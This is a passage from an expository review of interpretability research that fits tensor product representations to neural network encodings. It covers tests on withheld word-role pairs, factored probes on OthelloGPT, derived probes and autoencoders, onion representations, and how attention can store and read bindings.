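McCoy and colleagues ran this test on the small networks, on the period vectors of seven language models and on GPT-OSS. They fitted DISCOVER's formula as before, but without certain content-role pairs in the data. For the letter networks, no list in the fitting data had A in first place, B in second, or any other pair in this series up to F in sixth. They also removed the matching pairs for positions counted from the right. The data still included each of these letters in other positions and each of these positions with other letters.

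A formula that encodes nothing about the missing pairs could still do fairly well by elimination. For the list A M C D Q W, for example, the formula might have been fitted without any data on A in first place, C in third or D in fourth. If it places M, Q and W correctly, three letters and three gaps remain. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to fill the gaps, so a random guess is right one time in six. With n missing pairs, the chance is 1/n!.

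This generous baseline is 100% for one missing pair, so lists with only one missing pair can't provide any evidence. It falls to 50% for two, 17% for three, 4% for four and 0.8% for five. McCoy and colleagues count a result above the baseline for any of these numbers of missing pairs as evidence that words and roles combine systematically, since a low score for other numbers could come from noise.

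The formula needed some help to pass. If its filler and role vectors are long enough, it can give every pair an independent vector and learn nothing that would carry over to a missing pair. To discourage this, McCoy and colleagues added a penalty to the squared error:

λ(‖F₁‖ + ‖F₂‖ + … + ‖R₁‖ + ‖R₂‖ + …)

Here F₁ is the list of every filler's first entry, R₁ is the same list for the roles, and so on. The bars stand for length. Leaving whole dimensions unused can lower the penalty, and the words then have to share the dimensions that remain.

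They chose the penalty strength, λ, by trying several values on one group of missing pairs, then ran the final test on another group. The table gives accuracy on the first group, so the figures in the last column are slightly too high.

| Encodings | Missing pairs | Chance baseline | Without penalty | With best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, copying | 2 | 50% | 77% | 98% |
| Recurrent network, interleaving | 2 | 50% | 70% | 88% |
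| Bottleneck transformer, interleaving | 2 | 50% | 54% | 97% |
| Period vectors, Gemma and OLMo | 5 | 0.8% | 0% | 86% |
| Period vectors, Llama | 5 | 0.8% | 0% | 90% |
| GPT-OSS, arithmetic | 2 | 50% | 8% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS, syllogisms | 2 | 50% | 79% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS, code execution | 2 | 50% | 93% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS, three sentence tasks | 2 | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The change for the period vectors, from 0% to almost 90%, is so large that one might suspect the penalty itself produced it. McCoy and colleagues checked the method on two encoders whose structure they knew. One was a TPR with random filler and role vectors, and the other was the encoder that gives every letter-position pair its own random vector. They trained only the decoders, because training the encoders might have made the pair vectors systematic. Both networks then copied more than 99% of lists correctly.

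When pairs were missing, DISCOVER generalized well for the TPR but failed completely for the encoder with random pair vectors. A penalty on the formula can help it find shared parts, but it can't make a network's encodings predictable if they share no parts.

In the final test on letter networks, with several pairs missing, average accuracy was well above the baseline for every combination of network and task except the standard transformer on the interleaving task. For some of the other combinations, accuracy varied widely between runs. The exception is odd, because the formula had scored 100% for that transformer on the two pairs used to choose the penalty. Those pairs involved only B and E, so they may have been unusually easy.

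The standard transformer is also the least informative of the four networks here. Each of its vectors holds one letter, so it could add a letter vector to a position vector, and the formula could predict missing pairs without any multiplicative binding. If a vector holds several letters, addition would not preserve which letter goes with which position, so good results for the recurrent network and the bottleneck transformer are more convincing.

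For period vectors, the formula beat the baseline in all seven language models, on both lists and two-clause sentences. The only exceptions were the first layers of some models, where the vectors probably did not yet contain much information about the preceding words. For GPT-OSS, the formula clearly beat the baseline on five of the six tasks but not on arithmetic.

McCoy and colleagues don't explain the failure on arithmetic. One possible reason is that the formula had few fillers to learn from, since they removed three of the nine non-zero digits, both positive and negative, from each position. GPT-OSS may also do part of the calculation while it reads the problem. The contribution of 3 would then depend on the number it multiplies, and no fixed vector for 3 in that position could predict it. A small error in a number's vector may also be enough to make the answer wrong.

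The sentences in these tests were very uniform. For GPT-OSS, every sentence in the passive and present-tense tasks followed a single 19-word pattern, with two prepositional phrases and two relative clauses. This was because, if the structure varied, "doctor" might be missing as a subject but still occur in the same numbered position in another role, and the formula could learn from that. The results therefore show that words combine systematically with positions in a fixed pattern, but they don't separate grammatical roles from word order.

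Within these limits, the test shows that these encodings do not consist only of unrelated vectors for each word-role pair. When the formula is fitted to a word in some roles, it usually predicts the word's contribution in others. McCoy and colleagues leave open the possibility that some pairs also have extra vectors of their own.

### Known words in new positions

The missing pairs were absent only from the formula's data. The networks' training data included them, or at least nobody had deliberately excluded them. When researchers have withheld combinations from a network's training, the network has often failed on them.

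Holyoak and Hummel describe a network that the psychologist Mark St. John trained in 1992 on a million very short stories, such as one in which someone decides to go to the beach and then drives there. When the network read that George had decided to go to the airport, it typically predicted that he would drive to the beach or the restaurant, the destinations it knew from training. It had learned what people do in particular stories, but not the general rule that they drive to the place they have decided to go.

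The COGS test, which Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen published in 2020, addresses the question about fillers and roles more directly. A network takes an English sentence and produces a formal description of its meaning. Some words appear in only one grammatical position during training and in another during the test. Networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made errors when it appeared as an object. A network that encodes "hedgehog" and "object" as independent parts should be able to combine them correctly.

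The 2020 scores are weak evidence about the large language models of 2025 and 2026. The training text of those models contains "hedgehog" many times as both subject and object, so the original test sentences no longer contain new combinations for them. A fair test would need invented words, or a model whose training text the experimenters controlled. McCoy and colleagues still describe poor generalization to new combinations as a consistent finding about neural networks, but the most recent work they cite for it, from 2025, is about how robustly language models reason by analogy, not about words in new grammatical positions. It is therefore unclear whether a current model would still fail a COGS-style test with words that were new to it.

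Networks with systematic encodings might fail on new combinations because training organizes only the combinations it includes. McCoy and colleagues illustrate this with word2vec, a 2013 program that learns one vector for each word in its vocabulary. In a well-known result, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is approximately the vector for "queen". Some researchers have questioned this result. Even if it holds, word2vec is only a lookup table, and nothing in its design forces related words to have related vectors. If "queen" never occurred in the training text, its vector would stay arbitrary, and the equation would fail for that word.

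A network might learn systematic encodings for every content-role pair in its training data and still fail to encode a new pair suitably. An analyst who fitted a TPR to the training pairs could then predict what the new pair's encoding should be, even though the network would produce something else.

McCoy and colleagues offer this only as a possibility, and the comparison with a lookup table is imperfect because word2vec stores each vector separately, while a transformer processes every word with the same weights. Training on "dog" as an object should therefore help at least somewhat with "hedgehog" as an object. The failures on COGS show that this help is often insufficient, but they don't show the reason.

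The fault could also be in the decoder, the part of the network that reads the encoding. To find out, an experimenter could train a network without "hedgehog" as an object, use DISCOVER to predict the missing encoding, and give that prediction to the decoder. If the decoder produced the right answer, the encoder would be at fault. If it still failed, the decoder would be unable to use even a perfectly regular encoding.

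Results from some purpose-built networks suggest that the encoder matters a great deal. For example, the dictionary method D3 let a memory network handle new pairs of symbols just by improving how the network found the fillers and roles in the input.

If the explanation in terms of familiar combinations is right, Fodor and McLaughlin were partly right. An ordinary network can acquire systematic encodings, which they doubted, but only where its training happens to produce them. Nothing in the network guarantees that if it learns "Jack loves Jill", it will also learn "Jill loves Jack".

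### Symbols as dispensable, implemented or approximate

Cognitive scientists disagree about what results like these mean for theories of the mind. Eliminativists think the success of neural networks makes symbols dispensable. They see symbolic theories as sometimes useful rough descriptions, but not as accounts of what the network or brain is really doing. Implementationalists, including Fodor and Pylyshyn, think a network can behave like a symbol system only by implementing one. In 1988, Smolensky proposed a position between these, now called limitivism, which holds that networks approach symbol systems in some limit but in practice only approximate them.

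McCoy and colleagues argue that their results count against eliminativism, because ordinary networks developed symbolic structure without being designed for it, and editing that structure changes the networks' behaviour. This is a good argument for the tasks they tested, but those tasks all follow strict rules, and eliminativists have usually emphasized parts of language that don't, such as meanings that shift gradually with context. The structure may also depend on the training data, since language models learn from text written by people, who may use symbols themselves.

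They argue against implementationalism by pointing out that the fit is imperfect. Edits to GPT-OSS succeeded 90.3% of the time, whereas a true symbol system should respond correctly to every edit. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because even a perfectly symbolic network would fail some edits if the fitted vectors were slightly wrong. The period decoder provides better evidence, since it scored 96% on fitted vectors but only 71% on the real ones it had learned from.

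How much this counts against implementationalism depends on what an implementation is. For Guarini, a system implements a symbolic account only if the account describes the system's behavior completely and precisely, so even small deviations would rule out implementation. Aydede argues that a system has a language of thought if its representations have structured parts and its processes respond to that structure, however the parts are stored. By that standard, a TPR that works as Smolensky intended is a new kind of language of thought rather than an alternative to one.

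Limitivism is also hard to test in its present form, because McCoy and colleagues don't commit to a particular limit. The candidates they list include more training, more computation, higher numerical precision and less noise. Each leads to a different prediction. For instance, if the relevant limit is the amount of training, successive copies of a model saved during training should get steadily closer to an exact TPR.

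The deviations from exact structure could be noise, or they could let a network combine strict rules with vaguer statistical knowledge. Replacing GPT-OSS's input encodings with fitted TPRs, which removes the deviations, barely lowered its accuracy on the six tasks, so the deviations contribute little to those tasks. They are more likely to matter in ordinary prose, where the meaning of a word like "clever" depends on whom it describes, but nobody has yet tried the replacement there.

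## What the factored form adds to other interpretability methods

Most of the older tools for reading and editing language models produce a list of directions, one per concept, in keeping with the linear representation hypothesis. Wattenberg and Viégas object that this treats an encoding as a bag of features and omits how the features relate to each other. Few computer programs store their data as a plain set of items, and neural networks may need more structure too.

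A list of features can also be misleading. Suppose a layer adds information about the previous word to each token's vector x, giving x + Ay, where y is the previous word's vector and A is a fixed matrix. Every feature vector v then has a second version, Av, which represents the same feature in the previous word. A method that searches for features would find both and list them as unrelated. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features. If the layer instead binds features with an outer product, m features can produce up to m² combinations, many of which will be too rare to find. The list might include "inspiring" and "architecture" but omit "inspiring architecture".

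Several studies have found that the best direction for predicting a model's behaviour is sometimes not the best one for changing it. Wattenberg and Viégas conjecture that echo features could explain this. A probe trained on the last word of a prompt might detect toxic language through Av, the echo of the word before. Subtracting Av would then have little effect if the model's next word depends mostly on v.

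One suggestive case is a 2023 catalogue of language model features, which has one feature for prepositions in scientific text and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but none for English prepositions in general. If researchers could factor such a catalogue into a few basic parts, it would be shorter and much easier to understand.

### Squares and colours on an Othello board

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, factored the 192 directions that linear probes use to read the board from the encodings of OthelloGPT. This eight-layer transformer learned from 20 million Othello game transcripts, and its only task is to predict which moves are legal next. Its input is a list of moves such as "D3", and nothing in its training data describes the board, yet the probes can read the board with 99%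 accuracy. Each of the 64 squares is empty, holds a piece of the player about to move or holds an opponent's piece, so the probes need 64 × 3 = 192 directions.

The factored probe treats squares as roles and the three states, which Lee and colleagues call colours, as fillers. A linear map M turns the encoding h into a matrix, and the probe scores colour c on square s as

score = r_s · M(h) f_c

where r_s is the vector for the square and f_c the vector for the colour. With 52 entries per square and two per colour, this probe also reached 99%. It has 56,582 parameters, about 58% of the 98,304 in the ordinary probes.

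Most of that saving comes from removing redundancy in the ordinary probes, not from separating squares from colours. The ordinary probes turn three scores per square into probabilities that depend only on the differences between the scores, so two directions per square are enough. Each encoding has 512 numbers, so 128 directions need 65,536 parameters. The factored probe is only about 14% smaller than this reduced version.

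Lee and colleagues also checked whether compressed ordinary probes would do as well as the factored probe. Compressed to the factored probe's size with a standard method, the ordinary probes reached only 85%. They needed about 50% more parameters than the factored probe to reach 99%. The comparison somewhat favours the factored probe, because the researchers trained it for the task but compressed the ordinary probes only after training.

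A factored probe's high accuracy is not evidence that OthelloGPT's own encodings have shared parts. In a control, the researchers gave every square-colour pair its own random vector and encoded each board as the sum of the vectors for its 64 squares. A factored probe reached 99% accuracy on these encodings too, although the vectors had no shared parts.

The square vectors provide better evidence. In the probe for OthelloGPT, about 60% of the vectors nearest to a square's vector belong to that square's neighbours on the board. The number of rows and columns between two squares accounts for 54% of the variation in the similarity of their vectors, compared with 24% in the random control. As with any fitted TPR, other square vectors would fit equally well. But the control used the same boards and the same kind of probe, so the difference probably comes from OthelloGPT's encodings.

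To test whether the factored probe captures something that OthelloGPT uses, Lee and colleagues edited the model's encodings. They calculated how the matrix changes when a square changes colour, r_s ⊗ (f_new − f_old), and used an approximate inverse of M to convert this into a change in the encoding, a method similar to constituent surgery on GPT-OSS. On 1,000 test boards, OthelloGPT's predicted moves then matched the legal moves on the altered board with almost no errors, even after edits to several squares. For each board, they tried every combination of ten edit strengths, which makes success easier than with one fixed strength. Edits with the ordinary probes worked about equally well.

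The factored probe's score is a linear function of h, so it gives an ordinary linear probe for each square-colour pair, whose direction can be calculated from r_s, f_c and M. When each square's vector had 64 entries, these directions were almost identical to the ones Lee and colleagues had trained separately. But 64 entries are enough for the squares' vectors to be independent of one another, so the factored probe only rewrites the 192 directions in another form. The similarity was still high with 56 entries, which are too few for all the vectors to be independent.

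Lee and colleagues don't claim that OthelloGPT computes tensor products or stores squares and colours separately. Othello is also an unusually favourable case because, unlike ordinary language, it has a fixed set of squares, each with exactly one state at any time.

### Analogies and probes from one formula

Zhang and McCoy apply the idea to language models and derive four existing tools from a single fitted TPR. They chose texts with a fixed structure so that the fillers and roles would be obvious. One set contains six-number sequences, which small recurrent networks copy or reverse. The fitted TPRs had an average substitution accuracy of 99.97% on these sequences. The other set contains 29,645 sentences of the form "the doctor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. On these sentences, the TPRs fitted embedding models better than language models.

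The simplest of the four tools is the additive analogy, familiar from "king" minus "man" plus "woman". In a linearly transformed TPR, subtracting the encoding of "the doctor will help the student" from that of "the lawyer will help the student" cancels the verb, the object and the constant b. What remains is

W((lawyer − doctor) ⊗ subject)

Adding this to the encoding of "the doctor will see the chef" gives the encoding of "the lawyer will see the chef".

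For analogies in the real encodings of number sequences, the nearest candidate was the right one 99.2% of the time. Offsets calculated from the TPR did as well or better on both kinds of text and needed only one run of the network instead of three. In ModernBERT, the calculated offsets had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 with the real ones.

This success supports the claim that encodings are sums, but it provides little evidence about whether words and roles are separate. Even if lawyer-as-subject and doctor-as-subject had unrelated vectors, the difference between them would be the same in every sentence. A more specific test would compare the lawyer-doctor offset for subjects and for objects.

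Linear probes follow from unbinding. To build a probe for the subject of a sentence from a TPR, with no further training, Zhang and McCoy subtract b, undo W, multiply by the unbinding vector u for the subject role, and take the dot product of the result with every filler vector. The score for a word with filler vector f is

score = f · W⁺(h − b) u

where W⁺ is an approximate inverse of W and its output is arranged as a matrix. Every step is linear, so the whole calculation is a linear probe. The probe for objects uses the same filler vectors and changes only u.

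The table compares the accuracy of trained and calculated probes in some of the tests.

| Network | What the probe reads | Trained | Calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Subject | 99.3% | 89.6% |
| ModernBERT | Object | 96.5% | 91.5% |
| EmbeddingGemma | Subject | 99.8% | 100% |
| Simple recurrent network, reversing | First number | 100% | 98.7% |
| LSTM, copying | Fifth number | 85.1% | 71.7% |
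| LSTM, reversing | First number | 65.9% | 75.6% |
| GRU, reversing | First number | 58.7% | 57.3% |

The calculated probes are usually a little worse than the trained ones, but they tend to do poorly in the same places. A GRU, or gated recurrent unit network, is a simpler relative of the LSTM.

W is hard to undo. For the simple recurrent networks and GRUs, it turns 4,096 products into 256 numbers, so no exact inverse can recover the original 4,096. Zhang and McCoy use an approximate inverse with an adjustable setting, which they choose by checking the result on 128 encodings whose fillers and roles they know. They say the setting is crucial and that they have no principled explanation for why the method works so well. They suggest the fitted TPRs may occupy only a small part of the available space.

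All the probes share their filler vectors, so their success suggests that the encodings share them too. Zhang and McCoy tested this more directly by leaving one number out of each position when they fitted the TPR. On sequences with at least one of the missing number-position pairs, substitution accuracy averaged 94%, ranging from 82% for the GRU that copies to 100% for both simple recurrent networks. Guessing by elimination can't explain this accuracy, because numbers can repeat within a sequence.

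For the embedding models, Zhang and McCoy fitted the TPRs to data that left out seven nouns as subjects and seven others as objects. The TPRs still accounted for 95% of the variance in sentences with a missing noun-role pair, compared with 97% in other new sentences. These results agree with McCoy and colleagues' tests on missing pairs, although Zhang and McCoy don't describe a penalty on the vectors like the one in those tests. In both studies, the pairs were missing only from the data used to fit the TPRs.

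### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns its own list of features without labels. It turns an encoding into feature strengths, most of them zero, and then tries to reconstruct the encoding by adding up the active features. Researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature means.

Zhang and McCoy built autoencoders from their TPRs by giving every word-role pair a feature, for example "actor as subject". With 77 subjects, 77 objects and five verbs, that makes 159 features. Each feature's strength is its probe's score, with negative scores set to zero. They compared these autoencoders with standard ones and with supervised ones, which are trained to match each feature to a particular pair.

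In the table, reconstruction is the percentage of variance recovered. Quality is the chance that a feature is stronger in a random sentence containing its pair than in a random sentence without it, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Model | Reconstruction: standard | Supervised | From TPR | Quality: standard | Supervised | From TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 98.0% | 96.8% | 92.9% | 72.5% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
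| EmbeddingGemma | 98.9% | 98.7% | 96.8% | 92.6% | 97.3% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 97.9% | 96.5% | 91.6% | 80.8% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 94.1% | 99.8% | 94.9% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 98.4% | 98.9% | 98.2% | 94.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.0% | 99.1% | 98.5% | 97.9% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

The supervised autoencoders are the fairer comparison for quality, since the TPR also relies on labelled words and roles. The calculated features are about as good as theirs, except in Qwen3-8B.

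The TPR for OLMo-2 accounts for only 64% of the variance in that model's encodings, but the autoencoder built from it recovers 98%. The autoencoder can recover more because it receives the real encoding as input and can give each feature any positive strength, whereas the TPR receives only the words and must treat each pair as present or absent. The 98% is therefore not evidence that the TPR describes OLMo-2 better than its own 64% fit suggests. Zhang and McCoy don't report how many of the calculated features are active in a typical sentence, so it is unclear how sparse these autoencoders are.

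The exercise shows how a list of 159 features can be described more simply, because the same 77 noun vectors produce the features for both subjects and objects. Wattenberg and Viégas hoped for this kind of factoring, though here the researchers supplied the factors rather than discovering them in an existing catalogue.

### Activation patching

Activation patching tests which vectors a network uses. An experimenter runs the network on two prompts, copies one vector from the first run into the second, and checks whether the output changes. Zhang and McCoy used prompts such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which the model should complete with "linguist". The other prompt replaced "linguist" with "actor". Copying the vector at the subject changed the answer in early layers, but in late layers only copying the vector at the final token did.

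If the vectors are TPRs, their values in the two runs should differ by W((linguist − actor) ⊗ subject). Zhang and McCoy therefore calculated the replacement vector by adding this difference to the vector from one run, without using the other run. They did this at every layer and 14 token positions and measured how far each replacement restored the expected answer. The results correlated with those of ordinary patching at 0.9998 for OLMo-2, 0.99999 for Qwen3-8B and 0.99991 for GPT-OSS.

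Correlations this high are easier to get than they seem. The formula predicts only a difference, so most of the replacement vector is a real encoding, including everything the TPR fails to explain. Many combinations of layer and position also have little or no effect under either method, and each of these counts as agreement in the correlation. The average error is more informative. For OLMo-2, it was about 0.001 on a scale where 1 means patching fully restores the answer. Even if all the error were in a tenth of the combinations, it would average only 0.01 there.

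The calculated differences were therefore very accurate for these prompts, but every prompt had the same template and only the subject changed. Giving each subject noun its own separate vector would predict the same differences, so the result doesn't require binding. The paper also doesn't explain how its one TPR per layer adapts to 14 positions, which makes the agreement hard to interpret in detail. McCoy and colleagues' edits to GPT-OSS were less accurate, but they are stronger evidence because they covered several tasks and moved words between roles.

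### A code chosen in advance

*Hyperdimensional Probe* (Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues, 2025) uses a probe that predicts a symbolic code from the encoding, whereas a fitted TPR predicts the encoding from words and roles. The researchers designed the symbolic code themselves.

The code gives each of 2,996 concepts a random vector of 4,096 entries, all 1 or −1. It binds two concepts with the elementwise product, written ⊙, adds the bound pairs, and keeps only the sign of each entry. For the analogy "Denmark : krone = Mexico : peso", the target is the sign of

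denmark ⊙ krone + mexico ⊙ peso

The language model reads the analogy without "peso", and a network with at least 55 million parameters learns to turn the model's encoding into the target. Multiplying the result by the vector for Mexico should give something close to the vector for peso.

Bronzini and colleagues tested six language models, from GPT-2 to Llama 4 Scout. On average, the probe found the missing word in 83% of analogies, while the models predicted it as the next word in 8% to 48% of cases. A sparse autoencoder had the missing word among its ten strongest features 46% of the time. When the researchers shuffled Llama 3.1's encodings so that they no longer matched the analogies, the probe's accuracy fell to 8%.

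The shuffling shows that the probe uses the encodings, but not that the missing word is in them. The test analogies were worded differently from the training ones ("Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to") but used the same pairs of words. A probe with 55 million parameters could detect "Mexico" in the encoding and supply "peso" from its training. Bronzini and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure how well their precautions work against this kind of learning. A test on pairs that never appear in the probe's training would show whether the missing word is in the encodings.

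The binding in the code also isn't evidence of binding in the language model, since the researchers chose the code and trained the probe to produce it. To show that the model uses such pairs, they would have to edit one and see whether the model's output changes. The main form of the probe maps only from encodings to codes, so an experimenter can replace "peso" with "krone" in the code but can't turn the edited code back into an encoding. Bronzini and colleagues also tried a two-way version for steering a model's text, but their main results come from the one-way probe. A fitted TPR allows this kind of edit because W turns any change in the bindings directly into a change in the encoding.

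### Encodings that linear probes miss

Some networks store sequences in a form that linear probes can hardly decode. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs of different sizes to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols drawn from a set of 30. The smallest networks did the task well, but linear probes recovered only about 1% of the sequences from their encodings.

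In these small networks, a symbol has nearly the same direction in every position, and its position determines its size. The researchers noticed this because the gates that let new symbols into the encoding close gradually as the sequence goes on. They also built a simple model of the process, in which each symbol is 0.4 times as large as the one before. It encodes the sequence a, b, c as

a + 0.4b + 0.16c

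The decoder outputs a first because a is the largest component. It then receives a as its next input and uses that input to subtract a from the encoding, which leaves b as the largest component. Csordás and colleagues call these onion representations because the network has to peel off each layer to reach the next.

A linear probe can't do this peeling. In the simple model, any linear measurement that responds to b in second place responds 2.5 times as strongly to b in first place, so a probe for the second symbol will mostly detect the first.

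The researchers compared two ways of changing a symbol in the encoding. One assumes that each position has a separate set of dimensions and replaces the contents of the set for the symbol's position. The other subtracts the old symbol and adds the new one, scaling both for the position.

| Units in the network | Sequences repeated correctly | Linear probe | Edit with separate dimensions | Edit with scaled symbols |
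|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 1% | 0% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 1% | 0% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 31% | 1% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 89% | 18% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 97% | 91% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 94% |

The larger networks have separate dimensions for each position, as expected under the linear representation hypothesis. Those with 128 and 256 units seem to store overlapping pairs of neighbouring symbols, at least in part. Lack of space is a likely reason for the onion form, since 30 symbols in nine positions would need 270 directions, and the encoding has only 48 or 64 numbers.

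Csordás and colleagues present this as a counterexample to the strong claim that networks store everything as separate directions, but it is not a counterexample to the TPR. The sum a + 0.4b + 0.16c is a TPR whose role vectors have a single entry each: 1, 0.4 and 0.16. Vectors with one entry can't be linearly independent, so no unbinding vector exists, and exact linear reading fails for the reason Smolensky's theory predicts. The edit with scaled symbols is a form of constituent surgery. It multiplies the difference between two symbols, entry by entry, by the position's vector of scales, which amounts to elementwise binding.

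Zhang and McCoy make a similar point about their GRUs and LSTMs, which have near-perfect substitution accuracy even where linear probes do badly. Their probe results partly fit the onion pattern. In the GRU that reverses sequences, probe accuracy rises steadily from 58.7% for the first number to 100% for the last two, and the network must output the last number first.

Fitting the whole encoding has an advantage over probing here, because an analyst using only linear probes might conclude that a small GRU had forgotten the sequence. How often this problem arises in language models is uncertain. Onion representations suit a sequence that the network reads out in a fixed order, and Csordás and colleagues found them only in small recurrent networks. They suspect that transformers could learn something similar, since large models also have to fit many features into limited space, but they didn't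 test this.

### Looking for roles in ordinary text

For texts with known roles, the factored form is useful mainly because it replaces several tools with one and can predict edits. A single TPR for the doctor-and-chef sentences provides probes for all three roles, 159 features, and the difference between the encodings of any two sentences. It seldom decodes an encoding more accurately than a tool trained specifically for that task.

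The analyst still has to supply the roles. Lee and colleagues name this as a limitation of their probe, which works only if the analyst knows what structure to look for. Bronzini and colleagues applied their method to freer text, using questions about Wikipedia passages, but they dropped the bindings and encoded each question as a plain sum of its concepts. They found that Llama 3.1's encodings became less related to the question as the model answered, especially when the answer was wrong. Because a plain sum doesn't record roles, this result covers content but not who did what to whom.

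Wattenberg and Viégas propose searching a catalogue of features for a single matrix that turns many of them into others. If a network uses TPRs, one matrix should turn cats-as-subject into cats-as-object, dogs-as-subject into dogs-as-object, and so on for every noun. An analyst could then discover the two roles from the pattern, without having specified them or labelled any subjects or objects.

The search would need a strict test, because if encodings have 4,000 entries, some matrix will turn any 4,000 linearly independent features into any other 4,000, even if the two sets are unrelated. To be convincing, a matrix would have to work on pairs of features that weren't used to find it. The catalogue would also lack rare combinations, so the method would probably work best for common words in common roles.

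## How transformers could build and read bindings

A fitted TPR describes an encoding but not the steps that produce it. In a transformer, attention must perform many of these steps, because only attention moves information between tokens.

### Attention as a store of bindings

An attention head uses three learned matrices to turn each token's vector into a key k, a value v and a query q. To process a token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token so far. A softmax turns these dot products into weights, and the head returns the weighted average of the values.

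Linear attention leaves out the softmax and uses the scores themselves as weights:

output = (k₁ · q) v₁ + (k₂ · q) v₂ + …

Multiplying the matrix v ⊗ k by q gives v times k · q, just as in unbinding, so the output is also

output = (v₁ ⊗ k₁ + v₂ ⊗ k₂ + …) q

The sum in brackets is a TPR with the values as fillers and the keys as roles, and the query is the unbinding vector. Suppose two tokens have the keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and the values (1, 2) and (3, 1). The sum is then the matrix for "cats chase dogs" from the running example, and the query (1, −0.75) returns (1, 2), the vector for cats.

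Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed that linear attention is equivalent to a design from the early 1990s in which one network, as it reads the input, changes the weights of a second network by adding outer products. The first network learns how to make these changes through ordinary training. Irie and Gershman, in *Fast Weight Programming and Linear Transformers*, trace the same idea through later alternatives to standard attention.

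The matrix stays the same size however long the text is, which saves memory but limits capacity. Keys with n entries allow at most n orthogonal roles, and beyond that number the values start to interfere. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber therefore changed the way the network writes to the matrix M:

M ← M + β(v − Mk) ⊗ k

Mk is the value the key k currently retrieves. If β is 1 and k has length 1, the update replaces the old value with the new one. This is the same operation as constituent surgery, except that the network performs it on its own memory.

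### What the softmax changes

With a softmax, a head can retrieve one value almost exactly even when the keys overlap. In the example, the query (10, 0) has scores of 10 and 6, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.982 and 0.018. The output is (1.04, 1.98), very close to the vector for cats. Linear attention would mix cats and dogs in a ratio of 5 to 3, and lengthening the query would not change the ratio.

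Softmax attention has to keep every key and value, because it applies an exponential to each score separately. Its memory is a growing list with one key and one value per token, and a value is tied to its key by coming from the same token. Mathematically, softmax attention still acts like a TPR with infinitely long role vectors, apart from the final step that makes the weights add up to 1. This is because the exponential of k · q is 1 + k · q + (k · q)²/2 + …, and by the similarity rule (k · q)² is the dot product of k ⊗ k with q ⊗ q.

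The language models that McCoy and colleagues studied all use softmax attention, so the derivation for linear attention doesn't explain why their vectors fit a TPR. The derivation also describes a head's memory of many tokens, while they fitted TPRs to the vectors of single tokens.

Ordinary heads could produce a sum of bindings in a single vector by a different method. Each head multiplies its output by its own matrix before adding it to the token's vector. If one head retrieves the subject and another the object, the vector for the final period receives A cats + B dogs, where A and B are the two heads' matrices. This is the matrix binding that Wattenberg and Viégas describe, and some W turns a TPR into exactly this sum. The network doesn't need to compute an outer product or multiply by a role vector, as the TP-Transformer does. The method is plausible, but good TPR fits don't show that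 trained models use it.

### A symbolic rule as a layer of attention

In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues built a transformer by hand to show that attention can carry out symbolic rules. Its task is to copy a pattern from one worked example. If the example turns B C V D E into D E V B C, then F G V J K L should become J K L V F G. The letters have no meaning, so the network can't rely on knowledge of words.

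Each token's vector has a separate block of numbers for each of several variables, including the token's symbol, the region of the prompt it belongs to, and its field, which is the slot of the pattern it fills. In the new question, F G is field 1, V is a fixed separator and J K L is field 2. The variables are roles and their values are fillers, so the whole vector is a TPR. The construction also works if the separate blocks are replaced by any set of orthogonal role vectors of length 1, which spreads every variable over all the units.

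The network runs one rule per layer. Suppose it has just written J, the first symbol of the answer. The rule for continuing a field works as follows:

1. The token for J produces a query that specifies three values: the previous symbol is J, the previous region is the new question, and the token is not the first in its field.
2. Every token has a key with its own values for these variables. Only the K in the new question matches.
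3. The value vector from that token contains the symbol K and the label for field 2. These overwrite the corresponding variables in the current token's vector, and the network writes K.

After L, no token matches, because L is the last symbol of its field. Other rules then look up which field follows field 2 in the worked example's answer, find the start of that field in the new question, and write V. These rules compare field labels instead of symbols, so they work the same way for any letters. But the rule for continuing a field finds its place by matching the content, J. It does the same job as an induction head, a type of attention head found in trained transformers.

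The full program has 24 rules for analysing the prompt and 7 for writing the answer. One compiler translates each rule into queries, keys and values, and a second turns those into numerical weights. Smolensky and colleagues also proved that their rule language can express any computable function.

People chose all the weights, so the result shows only what a transformer could do. In the authors' words, it addresses "*computability*, and not *learnability*". Unlike a standard language model, the network has only attention layers, and each query selects exactly one token. One rule also needs to look ahead at later tokens, which GPT-type models can't do.

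Trained networks were much less reliable on this task. In autumn 2024, GPT-4 completed 75 of 100 patterns correctly, and eleven other language models completed between 5 and 60. Three small transformers trained only on such patterns got between 86% and nearly 100% right on familiar symbols, but less than 1% right on symbols they had seen in training only in simple copying examples. They had apparently learned something tied to particular symbols, not the general rules that Smolensky and colleagues programmed.

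### Identifiers for entities and their properties

Much of the research on trained models is about how they recall which entity has which property. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) used short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. When asked where Bob lives, the model should answer Bangkok.

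They proposed that the model marks each pair with a binding identifier, a vector that doesn't depend on the names or countries. The token for Alice encodes Alice and identifier 0, and the token for France encodes France and identifier 0. Bob and Thailand get identifier 1. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country with the same identifier as Bob. Feng and Steinhardt suggest that the model simply adds the identifier to the content:

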